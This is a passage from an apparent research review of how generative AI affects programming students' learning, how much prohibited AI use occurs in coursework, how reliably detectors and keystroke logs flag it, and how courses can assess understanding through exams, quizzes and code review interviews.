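|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergh and Vassar | C exercises | 16 minutes with AI, 24 without | Gift voucher | AI group about 12 points lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | New Python library | About 2 minutes less with AI | Flat fee | AI group about 17 points lower |
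| Lehmann and colleagues | Short Python course | 45 minutes for everyone | €1 per correct test answer, plus a fixed fee | No significant difference |
| Contractor and Reyes | Reading and an essay | About 32 minutes for both groups | Lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays, plus a fixed fee | AI group 7 points higher, then 4 |

The type of task probably matters most. Contractor and Reyes tested whether students knew facts and ideas about a topic, and a chatbot can supply these directly. Students with AI also spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. In a programming exercise, students practice by writing the code, so if a chatbot writes it for them, they may have nothing left to do but read the result.

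When students can stop whenever they like, some use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes kept both groups in the room for the same half hour, so their experiment shows what students can learn from AI in a fixed time. It did not test what happens when AI lets them finish homework in ten minutes. But shorter study time cannot explain every difference in learning, because Shen and Tamkin found a large gap between two groups that spent about the same time.

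Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish the tasks as fast as they could and paid them $150 regardless of their quiz scores. Lehmann and colleagues paid students for correct answers on the final test, and Contractor and Reyes asked students to study as they would for a college assignment. The two experiments that rewarded learning are the only two in the table that found no loss. No one has tested the effect of payment separately, but courses make a similar choice when they decide whether to grade homework, which rewards the submitted code, or an exam without AI, which rewards what the student has learned.

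Finally, the effect of ChatGPT differs between stronger and weaker students. When Lehmann and colleagues divided their students by score on the first test, ChatGPT helped the stronger half by about 2.5 questions more than the weaker half. On the final test, it made almost no difference to the weaker half (0.04 questions). Lehmann and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT harms students who start with less knowledge, but this harm appears only when the analysis compares students who completed equal numbers of exercises. ChatGPT widened the gap in scores because stronger students gained from it, as they also did in Yi and colleagues' trial.

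### Asking for an explanation or for the code

Within each experiment, people used the same chatbot in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers with AI and sorted 24 of them into six styles:

| Style | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
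| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had AI find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people who asked for explanations averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. The two people with the highest average also had AI write the code but then made sure they understood it, so having AI write the code does not explain the difference.

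The lowest scores came from people who kept asking the assistant to find their errors. This skips the part of the work that teaches debugging, though many teachers would consider it more acceptable than asking for a finished program. These four people also took the longest, so they may have been struggling from the start. Because the developers chose their own styles and the groups are tiny, Anthropic's summary does not claim that the styles caused the scores.

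An accident in the German laboratory suggests that students delegate more when they can copy and paste. The laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting during Lehmann and colleagues' first experiment, but allowed it during the second, three weeks later. Students with ChatGPT sent it an average of 7.7 messages in the second experiment, compared with 4.5 in the first. The share of messages asking for a solution rose from 42% to 64%, while the share asking for an explanation fell from 31% to 18%. In 42% of the requests for a solution, the student had not yet tried the exercise.

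Students who could paste completed 1.7 more exercises, but they answered 1.4 fewer test questions than students who had completed the same number of exercises without pasting. These effects roughly cancelled out. The test comparison is less informative because a pasted answer counts as a completed exercise, so it mainly confirms that students learn less from an exercise they paste than from one they solve. Students asked for fewer solutions when they had to retype everything, which is a more useful finding. A course could add this small inconvenience to its own software, but not to a chatbot in another browser tab.

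In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 61% of AI users worked with the chatbot, mostly by asking it to explain things, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. Students who had it do the work submitted much better essays than students without AI, but this advantage was gone a week later. Their later test scores were 0.24 standard deviations below those of students without AI, while students who worked with the chatbot scored 0.24 above. Neither difference is significant, and very few students had the chatbot do everything.

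Better evidence comes from experiments that steer a randomly chosen group of learners towards a particular way of using AI. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four of them, learners scored higher on later tests when the design steered them away from delegating work to the AI, with gains of 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four compared GPT Tutor with GPT Base. The two exceptions are a reason not to rely on advice or guardrails alone. One is the Iris trial. In the other, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores.

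Asking for hints can also go wrong. One of Bergh and Vassar's students told ChatGPT to reply with questions and next steps instead of solutions. ChatGPT repeated and contradicted itself, and the student ran out of time on the second of the three tasks. Course tutors with access to the exercise, the code and the test results should do better, but a student who tries to use a general chatbot responsibly may get poor help and be tempted to ask for the answer next time.

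Students may not notice when they are learning less. In the German experiments, students with ChatGPT rated their learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than their progress would predict. But in Shen and Tamkin's study, the developers with AI reported learning less than those without it.

All these experiments used chat assistants or tools that generate short pieces of code, and none used a coding agent. Shen and Tamkin make the plausible but untested prediction that agents will reduce learning further because people no longer have to think about what to ask.

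### Evidence from longer periods

Lehmann and colleagues also studied 113 students in two master's-level programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. They could not see who used ChatGPT, so they had it answer each homework question 50 times and measured how closely each student's code resembled the most similar answer. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from differences between students, they used outages that made it unavailable to some students while they were working.

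Students whose earlier answers had resembled ChatGPT's got lower grades on later questions. The estimate based on outages is that submitting one answer identical to ChatGPT's lowers the grade on every later question by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction of this effect is believable, but the size seems too large. The average similarity to ChatGPT's answers was 0.42, so a student who copied ten answers instead of submitting typical code would lose about 0.35 on each later question, in courses where the average grade was 0.95. Students could also use ChatGPT for the later questions, so these grades do not measure what they could do alone.

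*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted after ChatGPT's release improved less. A difference of one standard deviation in this measure went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. There was no significant association among users who had reached two elite contests that ban AI. In one of these contests, recent entrants whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-assisted pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams.

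The study cannot show that AI caused any of this, because Yao does not observe AI use. He infers it from three signs: solving more problems at the first attempt, making fewer attempts per problem, and resubmitting less often in quick succession. A user who plans carefully and tests code before submitting, or who is simply improving, would show the same signs. The shift in practice also does not coincide closely with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Even where the signs do reflect AI use, users choose whether to use it, and those who are losing interest may both delegate more and improve less. Codeforces also does not supervise its contests, so some users may have earned their ratings with AI.

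Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI screen out people who had AI do the work when they practised, but not those who used it as an aid. This would explain the different results for elite contestants. However, these contestants differ greatly from CS1 students, most of whom have never practised without AI available.

### Giving up sooner

The main evidence on persistence comes from fraction and reading tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could get answers from GPT-5. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a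 sign of giving up.

| | Solved, with earlier AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, with earlier AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the difference between people with and without AI. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could pass this filter by asking for answers. Together with an attention check, the filter removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant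 (p = 0.239). The reading experiment did find a significant difference in skipping (p = 0.008), but it had only 168 participants.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. These people skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints. This fits the pattern in programming, but such comparisons can mislead. People in the AI group who ignored the AI solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group solved 77%. Neither group had used AI, so the difference probably comes from the kind of person who chooses to ignore it.

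Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why participants gave up. After getting answers in seconds, people may feel that ordinary work takes too long. They may also lose the chance to discover that they can solve hard problems, and so stop expecting to. Both explanations could apply to a beginner facing her first error message without a chatbot. But the researchers tested participants immediately after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. Participants also received the same pay whether they tried or not, whereas a CS1 student loses marks for skipping an exam question, so some may have skipped questions because losing the assistant annoyed them.

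The closest evidence from programming, a trial by Zhou and colleagues, is mildly reassuring. CS1 students showed no sign of depending on GPT-4's explanations of compiler errors once the explanations stopped. But they had to fix the code themselves throughout, so the trial does not show what happens to students who are used to getting finished programs.

### Losing a skill

The claim of skill atrophy among programming students most clearly lacks long-term evidence. None of the studies above measured students' unaided programming skill before and after months of AI use. The experiments on failing to learn at least include tests up to a week later, and Codeforces provides years of records, though these are hard to interpret.

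The best-known figures on skill loss come from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found at least one growth of a certain type fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. These doctors already had the skill, so this is a better test of skill loss than any of the programming experiments. But as Trattner notes, a before-and-after comparison does not separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes over the same period.

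Trattner also describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework marks rose and their marks on closed-book exams fell. The researchers compared students who started at different times, which rules out some other explanations but is less reliable than random assignment. Exams also cover new material each term, so lower marks could mean that students learned less of it, not that they forgot what they knew. According to Contractor and Reyes, the drop in exam marks was concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest, and AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored just as well on exams.

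Shen and Tamkin's developers had years of Python experience, but the quiz covered only the library they had just started using, so it did not measure whether they had lost skills they already had. Similarly, if a student passes CS1 without AI and then has an agent write all her code in CS2, her CS2 marks will not indicate whether she can still write the averaging function. Someone would have to ask her to write it again without the agent.

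## How much coursework is done by AI against the rules, and can it be detected?

Estimates of how many programming students use AI against their course's rules range from about 10% to nearly 50%. They differ by course and year, and by whether researchers question students or inspect their code. Software can flag submissions for closer review, especially if it records how the student wrote the code, but it cannot prove that a particular student used AI.

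### The rule defines the offence

Using AI is misconduct only if the course forbids it. CS50, for example, lets students ask its own chatbot, the Duck, why a loop crashes, but forbids asking ChatGPT the same question. Other courses allow both or neither.

Many rules are also vague about how much help is too much. A student stuck on the price function could ask a chatbot what "list index out of range" means, paste in her code and ask where the bug is, ask for a corrected version of one line, or ask for the whole function. Most teachers would accept the first request and object to the last, but they would disagree about the other two. Students disagree too. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey of computing students at several institutions, 43% of university students and 65% of high school students considered it ethical to have AI generate small parts of an assignment.

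Some students don't know whether they have broken a rule. For *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, Delphino (2025) asked students who had admitted to prohibited AI use for an interview, and only one accepted. This student had used ChatGPT to get code into the structure that the autograder required, and had not disclosed it "mostly because there was no policy".

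### What students admit

In a 2026 UK survey, 94% of students used AI for assessed work, up from 53% two years earlier (*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, 2026). These figures include permitted use, so they don't measure cheating.

The largest survey that asked about cheating covered more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 US public research universities. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley ran it with researchers from Cornell and the University of Technology Sydney and published the results in *Science* in May 2026. Maya Kapoor, who interviewed him for his university, reports that about two-thirds of respondents used generative AI and almost 40% used it at least monthly. At least 9% of the users, or about 6% of all respondents, had cheated with it. The share was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users.

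Chirikov's team used indirect questioning, which makes honest answers easier because respondents don't have to admit directly to cheating. In one common form, half the respondents see a list of four harmless activities and report only how many they have done. The other half see the same list with cheating added. If the averages are 2.10 and 2.19, about 9% of people have cheated.

Even so, Chirikov calls the figure conservative, because students still had to recognise that their use was not allowed. The students answered in spring 2024, and he told Kapoor that the survey already feels as if it came "from a past life". Two years later, 84% of students surveyed at one US university said they used generative AI at least once a week (*Research paper: Undergraduate usage of generative AI in spring 2026*). The 9% also covers all subjects, and students in science and engineering cheated less than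 others.

Surveys of computing students produce much higher numbers. Delphino questioned a class of about 120 in Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science. Of 49 students with valid answers, 14 (just over 28%) said they had generated code for a programming assignment when the teacher did not allow it. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 41% if those 49 were a random sample, but students who answer a survey about cheating are not. These students were also not beginners. Delphino intended the study to test whether students would admit to such things at all, and it showed that some would.

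In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?*, 51% of university students said they had never used AI inappropriately, so up to 49% had done so at least once. The wording probably explains much of the gap between this figure and Chirikov's 9%, since a student who once asked a chatbot to fix a loop may call that inappropriate but not cheating.

Students tend to report more misuse by others than by themselves. *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026) describes a working paper in which a minority of US college students said they had AI write essays or solve problem sets, while most said they knew someone who did. Some of these students surely underreported their own use, but both answers can be true, because twenty students may know the same classmate who boasts about using ChatGPT. In Delphino's online class, where students seldom meet, only 22% knew of someone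 who had broken the rules, which was lower than the share who admitted breaking them. Students' reports about their peers are therefore a poor measure of how many cheat.

### From Chegg to ChatGPT

Researchers can look for traces of AI use in students' code instead of relying on students' honesty. Chen, Lewis and colleagues (2024) did this in *Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI* for an introductory Python course for non-technical majors at a large US university. They compared 550 students in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT was widespread, with 433 in spring 2023. One of the spring students read a question and produced a seven-line program in 17 seconds.

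The team looked for four markers in correct homework answers: Python features that the course had not taught, comments, unnecessary print statements, and code outside the function that the question asked for. This version of the averaging function has two of them:

```python
def average_positive(numbers):
    # Keep only the positive numbers
    positives = [n for n in numbers if n > 0]
    if not positives:
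        return 0
    return sum(positives) / len(positives)
```

The comment is one marker, and the list comprehension (the compact loop inside square brackets) is another. But a student who learned Python at school might write the same code.

To test how reliable the markers are, Chen, Lewis and colleagues checked them against programs whose origin they knew. About 85% of the solutions they collected from ChatGPT and from answer-sharing sites such as Chegg had at least one marker. Markers were about ten times as common in homework as in supervised exams, where students had no access to either source. The researchers infer that about one in ten marked homework answers was the student's own work.

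Plagiarism rose modestly in spring 2023, by about 0.43 standard deviations, and its source changed. Comments, which are typical of ChatGPT's answers, became more common, while print statements and test code, which are typical of the answer-sharing sites, became rarer. Untaught features also became more common, but the change of source doesn't explain this, because they appeared about equally often in both sources. The results suggest that ChatGPT at first mainly gave students who were already copying a faster and cheaper way to do it. The data come from one course in the first semester after ChatGPT's release, when the model was far weaker than today's.

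In *Detecting AI Generated Code in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), Ramachandra and colleagues report that their CS1 course cited about 10–15% of roughly 350 students for copying directly from LLMs. The true share who copied was probably higher, since a course is unlikely to catch everyone.

### Purdue's Argus

The highest estimate based on code comes from Purdue University. In *Argus*, Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) describe software that ranks students by how closely their work resembles AI-assisted work. They used it in a large C programming course in spring 2026 and also ran it on records from five earlier spring semesters. They call the course both CS2 and introductory, so its students may be further along than those in a typical CS1.

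Argus depends on an unusually good record of how students work. Students write their programs on a university server, which saves a copy, called a commit, whenever they compile their code against the course's hidden tests. Students are told about this. Staff can therefore see whether a program was built up gradually or appeared all at once.

Argus checks every commit for C features that the course has not taught and for style that departs from the course's conventions. One indicator is the `inline` keyword, which professional programmers use to speed up function calls but is pointless in a homework exercise. Another is a comment that names an AI model, left by a student who copied too much. Each indicator's weight depends partly on how often staff have seen it in LLM output. The weight shrinks if many students in the class use the same feature, so an assignment that requires a certain technique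 does not make everyone look suspicious.

Argus also compares the time between a student's first and last commits with the time the assignment should take. It records a burst when at least 30 new lines appear at 15 or more lines a minute, for example 40 new lines two minutes after the previous commit. The software adds these signs up to give a heuristic score, or H-score.

| Spring semester | Average H-score | Correlation with exam scores |
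|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 (one exam only) |
| 2022 | 0.5 | Near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | Near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

In 2026, three staff members also reviewed cases by hand. They independently examined the 300 students with the highest scores, along with anyone in the top 150 on a single assignment, and then met to agree on each case. Each reviewer spent about eight hours, with a median of 1.5 minutes per student. Racovan and colleagues write that the reviewers gave students "extreme benefit of the doubt". The reviewers flagged 267 (45.7%) of the 584 students who took the first midterm exam.

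Those 267 students averaged 61.9% on the three supervised exams, compared with 73.5% for the rest. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, those with two 65.0%, and those with five 59.0%. Racovan and colleagues conclude that students who rely heavily on LLMs do not develop the independent programming ability the course is designed to teach.

### How far the Purdue results can be trusted

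The data don't prove that conclusion, because weaker students have more reason to use AI. A struggling student who used AI but would have scored 60% on the exams anyway would have the same flag and score as one whose score fell to 60% because she used AI. The same explanation could account for the steady fall in scores from one flagged assignment to five, since the students who struggle most would also use AI most often.

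Chen, Lewis and colleagues handled this problem better by controlling for each student's score on the first supervised exam, which came before most of the copying. Among students with equal first scores, those with more marked homework answers did worse on the final. A 25-percentage-point increase in the share of answers marked predicted a final score roughly 10 points lower. Copying from ChatGPT did not predict significantly lower scores than copying from Chegg. These results make it more likely that copying itself reduces learning, though a student who falls behind after the first exam may both copy more and score less. Purdue holds three exams a semester, so Racovan and colleagues could run the same analysis.

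The rise in H-scores over six years is also hard to interpret. The team chose and weighted the indicators by giving old assignments to current frontier models and studying the output. Argus may therefore miss code from the models of 2023 and 2024, which wrote in a different style, so the low scores for those years don't show that few students used AI. Part of the rise from 1.8 to 11.9 could come from students using models more like the ones the team studied. Still, the rise is large enough that more AI use very likely contributed to it.

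Few students had an AI coding assistant in 2020 and 2022, and average scores were close to zero, so most honest students then did not write the kind of code that Argus flags. The weak positive correlation in 2020 suggests that the few who did were, if anything, slightly better than average. By 2026, high scores went with poor exam results. This reversal would be very surprising if the indicators still mainly picked out experienced programmers.

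The 45.7% depends on the reviewers' judgement, because nobody knows which students used AI. Among the 150 students with the highest scores, the reviewers found the evidence too weak in only four cases. In some of these, the bursts came from text that students had copied from the assignment description, and in others the student used untaught features consistently, as someone with experience would. The number may be this low because Argus ranks students very accurately, or because reviewers seldom overrule a high score after looking at the evidence behind it for 90 seconds. Since the three reviewers saw the same highlighted lines, they could easily have made the same mistake.

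Racovan and colleagues did not review any earlier semester by hand, so the error rate of their full procedure is unknown. Purdue could easily test how often it wrongly flags honest students by mixing unlabelled work from 2020 into the review. Any 2020 student the reviewers flagged for AI use would almost certainly be a false positive.

The estimate could also be too low. The reviewers did not examine every student, and students who retyped AI code slowly or asked for simpler code may have gone undetected. A large minority of this class probably used AI on at least one assignment. The 45.7% counts a student with one flagged assignment out of 13 the same as a student with eight, so it does not mean that AI wrote nearly half the coursework.

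Exam results cannot identify the individuals either. In spring 2026, a class in welfare economics at Brown University averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home midterm, but the 59 students who finished the course averaged 48.8 on the supervised final. Their professor concluded that at least 50 students had used AI. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, found almost no correlation between students' two scores (0.06). If the drop were due to something like nerves or a harder final, the expected correlation would be 0.4 to 0.7. Answers that were not the students' own could explain the low correlation, but so could a final on substantially different material. A student who fell from 98 to 45 may have cheated or may have had a bad day with unfamiliar questions.

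### Similarity checkers and AI-code detectors

Before LLMs, courses mainly caught copying with similarity checkers such as MOSS. MOSS breaks each program into short overlapping pieces, converts them into numerical fingerprints and reports pairs of programs that share unusually many. It works well when one student copies another's file and changes the variable names.

A chatbot can write a new program for each request, so two students who use it may submit code with little in common. As *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) explains, a plagiarism checker then has no source to match, so the generated program looks like original work. At Purdue in 2026, the plagiarism checker MOSS found only two or three suspicious cases per assignment, fewer than in earlier years, although reviewers suspected 267 students in the class of using AI.

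Similarity checkers do catch some generated code. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) found that programs from the same model can be similar enough to look suspicious. A course could use this by generating 50 solutions and adding them to the comparison. That would work best on long assignments. On short ones, such as a ten-line averaging function, there are few sensible ways to write the code, so honest students' work will match the generated solutions too.

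AI-code detectors try to judge each program on its own. Pan and colleagues, whose study Racovan and colleagues summarise, tested five detectors on 5,069 human-written Python solutions and on code that ChatGPT generated from 13 variants of the coding problems. The detectors' accuracies were near 50%, no better than guessing if half the programs are AI-generated. In another study that Racovan and colleagues cite, detectors that caught more AI code also mislabelled more human-written code as AI-generated, and small changes to the generated code sharply reduced detection.

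Detectors built for one course do much better. Ramachandra and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of student submissions and an equal number of AI-generated solutions. It scored 0.98 to 0.99 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only when a detector flags every AI-generated solution and no student's own work. But the course sets the same assignments every term, and the AI solutions came from particular models, so the detector may not work if the assignments change or students use another model. Students can also tell a chatbot to use only what the lectures have covered, which removes many of the signs that detectors and human reviewers look for.

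A detector's average error rate can hide large differences between programming languages. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) tested a detector on human code written before AI assistance was common and found that the false-alarm rate in the worst language was about ten times the overall rate. Highlighted lines and blocks were also much less reliable than the verdict on a whole file, even though a highlighted line feels to teachers like the most concrete evidence on the screen.

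### Timing and keystrokes

Records of how a student wrote a program give better evidence than the finished code. Provena, an extension for a popular code editor, logs each edit, lets a teacher replay the work and colours the code to show whether the student typed or pasted it.

Pasting alone is weak evidence that a student used AI. In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), 61.0% of the characters that CS1 students entered in autumn 2024 were pasted, although the course did not allow AI. When the course allowed AI a year later, the share rose only to 68.1%. Many students may already have been pasting from chatbots against the rules, but students also paste starter code and move their own work between files. An earlier plagiarism check based on keystrokes flagged nearly every file in one course because the assignments began with pasted starter code.

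The pattern of work over time is more revealing. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, trained software to recognise wholesale delegation, which means pasting in a finished program and then making a few small edits. The software detected this almost perfectly, misclassifying only one of 219 real programming sessions, but it often confused ordinary AI help with no AI help. This suits a course that permits some help, but a course with a complete ban would miss most violations.

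The high accuracy applies to simulated cheating. Davalos and Zhang had no records of students delegating real coursework, so they wrote a program that imitated it by adding most of the code in one or two large pieces. Their software then detected the behaviour they had specified. They acknowledge that a student who retypes AI code at a normal pace would escape a check based only on timing. Conversely, a student who drafts in another editor, works offline or pastes in the teacher's template leaves a record that looks like delegation.

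Retyping AI output also leaves some traces. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) cites a study of logs from one project in a CS1 course that banned AI. Most students whose work instructors judged highly suspicious had typed it rather than pasted it, but they spent little time working and wrote almost straight from top to bottom. A confident student who plans on paper may produce the same pattern without AI.

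Tracking also affects honest students. Tran and colleagues analysed survey answers from 73 of the 158 students enrolled in the course in spring 2026. Most accepted the recording, and 70% would be happy to keep using Provena if it had no bugs. But half worried that it would mistake their normal habits for cheating, and 14% said it made them less willing to experiment or make mistakes. One student "felt like I needed to be right the first time", which is a bad lesson for a beginning programmer. The students who answered may like the tool more than those who did not, and Price designed Provena.

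Students were divided on whether Provena deterred unauthorised help. About half (51%) agreed that it discouraged them from getting such help, but only 37% thought it discouraged others, and 60% believed that classmates still got it at least somewhat often. Staff made no accusations based on the logs that semester, so students never saw anyone get caught.

### How many flags are wrong?

The chance that a flag is correct depends on both the quality of the detector and how many students use AI. Suppose a detector in a course of 600 students flags 80% of those who use AI against the rules and 5% of those who do not. These assumed rates are better than most general detectors achieved in the tests above.

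| | If 45% use AI | If 10% use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students who use AI | 270 | 60 |
| Correctly flagged (80%) | 216 | 48 |
| Honest students | 330 | 540 |
| Wrongly flagged (5%) | 16.5 | 27 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 93% | 64% |

With the same detector, about one flag in 14 is wrong in the class where AI use is common, and more than one in three is wrong in the class where it is rare. A teacher who doesn't know how many students use AI can't tell which error rate applies. Even in the class where AI use is common, 16 or 17 honest students would face suspicion.

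The table covers a single check of each student, but Purdue's course has 13 assignments. If the detector's errors are independent across assignments, an honest student's chance of finishing the semester without a false flag is 0.95¹³, or 51%. In the class with 330 honest students, about 160 would be falsely flagged at least once. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found the same effect in real data. Text detectors rarely flagged individual essays written before ChatGPT's release, but they flagged a larger share of applicants, who had each submitted several essays.

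If the errors are independent, waiting for more than one flag greatly reduces the number of honest students wrongly suspected. Only about 14% of honest students would get two or more false flags in 13 assignments, and about 2% would get three or more.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. A student who learned C before university will use untaught features every week, and one who always drafts in another editor will always produce bursts. At the extreme, the detector would wrongly flag the same 5% of honest students on every assignment and nobody else. Far fewer students would be suspected, but each would have 13 flags and look guilty beyond doubt. Repeated flags of the same kind should therefore count for much less than they would if the errors were independent.

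### What a flag can justify

A flag is enough reason for staff to open the student's working history and, if something still looks odd, to ask the student about it, but it is not enough for a penalty. Racovan and colleagues use a high H-score to decide whose work to read first, never as evidence of misconduct. Davalos and Zhang would have teacher and student discuss a flag while looking at the same timeline, and would have the course tell students in advance what it records.

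A conversation with the student can produce evidence that detection software cannot. A student who wrote the list comprehension in the averaging function can usually explain what it does and where she learned it, and she may have older programs in the same style. A student who pasted it may admit it. But a student's inability to explain her code does not prove that an AI wrote it, since she may be nervous or a friend may have helped her. Universities should decide how to weigh such evidence through their disciplinary procedures.

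The argument for caution is that a false accusation can do lasting damage, whereas a missed case, according to Racovan and colleagues, harms only the student who cheated. But missed cases also harm other students. One student in the survey by Tran and colleagues was "sick and tired" of getting the same grade as someone who had spent ten minutes on the homework with AI. Missed cases are unfair to students like this one, and they make everyone's homework marks less informative. These harms still don't justify punishing someone based on a score.

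Some teachers avoid the question of who wrote the code. In the course that used Provena, instructors had filed many misconduct reports over AI use, which took up a disproportionate amount of their time. They switched to deducting marks for any language feature the class had not covered. They no longer have to prove cheating, but the rule also penalizes a student who learned list comprehensions on her own, so the course has to announce it clearly beforehand.

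Flags are most reliable as evidence about a whole class. If a teacher finds that the code in a third of submissions appeared all at once, she can conclude that homework marks no longer show who can program, even if she doesn't know which of those students used a chatbot. She can then change what counts towards the grade without accusing anyone.

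## How can a course test what students can do when AI can do the homework?

A course can treat homework as practice and base most of the grade on supervised work. It can then allow AI at home, because nobody has to prove who wrote the homework. The main ways to check understanding are supervised exams, short quizzes about each assignment, oral code reviews (interviews in which students explain and defend their code) and similar interviews by an AI. These methods test different skills, and weekly interviews by staff cost far more than the others.

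Some teachers have stopped marking homework for correctness. *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the mathematician Richard Borcherds now gives credit for any homework that arrives on time. Borcherds says that marking answers as right or wrong rewards AI use and "penalizes students for honesty". He also calls the new arrangement "not a very good system". One obvious flaw is that a student can earn the credit by handing in a chatbot's answers unread.

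Supervised checks give students a reason to understand what they hand in. In *AI Has Not Made Computer Science Assessment Obsolete*, Rane (2026) supports them from a teacher's point of view, arguing that even with a perfect AI detector, a teacher would not know whether a student had learned anything. Rane lets students use AI while they learn but expects them to explain, adapt and defend their work without it.

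### Supervised exams

A supervised exam in which students write code is the most direct test of whether they can do it alone. If the task is the function that averages positive numbers, a student with pen and paper has to plan the loop and remember the check for a count of zero, but she can't run her program. On a locked-down computer, she can run it, see it crash on [-3] and fix it, so the exam also tests debugging. A multiple-choice exam can test whether she can trace the function, but not whether she could have written it.

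Paper exams take little work to set up but a lot to mark. Marking 600 papers at ten minutes each takes 100 hours. Teachers at the workshop that Akbar and colleagues summarise called this marking painful, and one now has students type their answers on laptops in a supervised room so that software can do most of it. Some universities have testing centres, where students book a seat at a locked-down computer, so the exam takes up no class time. Exams are harder to supervise in distance courses. Remote supervision increasingly relies on recordings that software flags and staff must review, and workshop participants reported that privacy law rules out such recordings in some places.

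Exams give students little chance to plan, build and debug a program at a computer, so Yang, Dharm and Lin (2024) at the University of Washington turned to interviews about take-home work. Exams can also reveal a lack of practice too late. One workshop participant, who runs four 50-minute exams in a testing centre, saw scores fall by five points from one semester to the next, and students complained that they had run out of time. The teacher suspected that AI had been doing their assignments. This is a guess based on two different classes, but if it is right, the students had practised too little for weeks before an exam showed it.

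### A quiz on each assignment

Short quizzes can catch the problem sooner. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (Chung, 2026) describes a course at Lawrence Technological University in Michigan that allows AI on programming assignments, then gives closed-book written quizzes on them. Most assignments count for 2% of the course grade, and the quizzes count for 5% for each assignment they cover. Students might have to describe their algorithm in pseudocode, fill in missing lines, give the output of a piece of code or explain specified lines, such as "lines 40-50". For the averaging function, a quiz could have students explain what happens without the zero check and why the division comes after the loop.

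Chung found almost no correlation between how much AI students said they used and how well they did in the course (r = 0.105, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). But this is weak evidence because the course had only 14 students, 13 of them graduates. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.60, so AI use could go with much worse results or much better ones. The study also had no comparison group without quizzes, so it can't show what effect the quizzes had, though 93% of the students said the quizzes motivated them to read and understand their code.

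The quizzes use class time, and the only disadvantage Chung names is the extra work for the instructor. They can also fail when students memorise an explanation of a typical solution. Questions about each student's own program would make memorising harder, and Chung proposes having AI write them. For a large first course, a few quiz questions that software can mark are probably the easiest way to make students look at their code before they hand it in.

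### Utah State's weekly interviews

*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* describes a test of oral code review at Utah State University in autumn 2025. In the test, 96 CS1 students could use AI on their programming assignments without restriction. After each weekly assignment, every student had 48 hours to complete a 15-minute interview, usually with one of 11 trained teaching assistants. The interview was worth 70% of the assignment's grade and the code 30%. A student who missed the interview got zero for the whole assignment.

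The assistants practised in mock interviews and worked from a script for each assignment. The script template keeps the student's code hidden at first. The assistant asks about the problem for about a minute, then spends two minutes asking the student to explain the solution in plain English and say whether AI helped. Then they open the code, and the student spends three minutes matching each part of that explanation to the lines that carry it out. The assistant also runs the program on set test cases. A student who had pasted in the averaging function would need to know at least what the zero check is for.

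Students pasted code about as often as the previous year's class, which was not allowed to use AI, but they pasted more each time. Even so, the researchers found no significant drop in the time students spent on assignments or in how much they typed. They suggest that students kept working on the code because they had an interview to prepare for.

The two supervised exams were identical to those of the previous two years, when the same instructor taught the course:

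| | Compared with autumn 2023 | Compared with autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|
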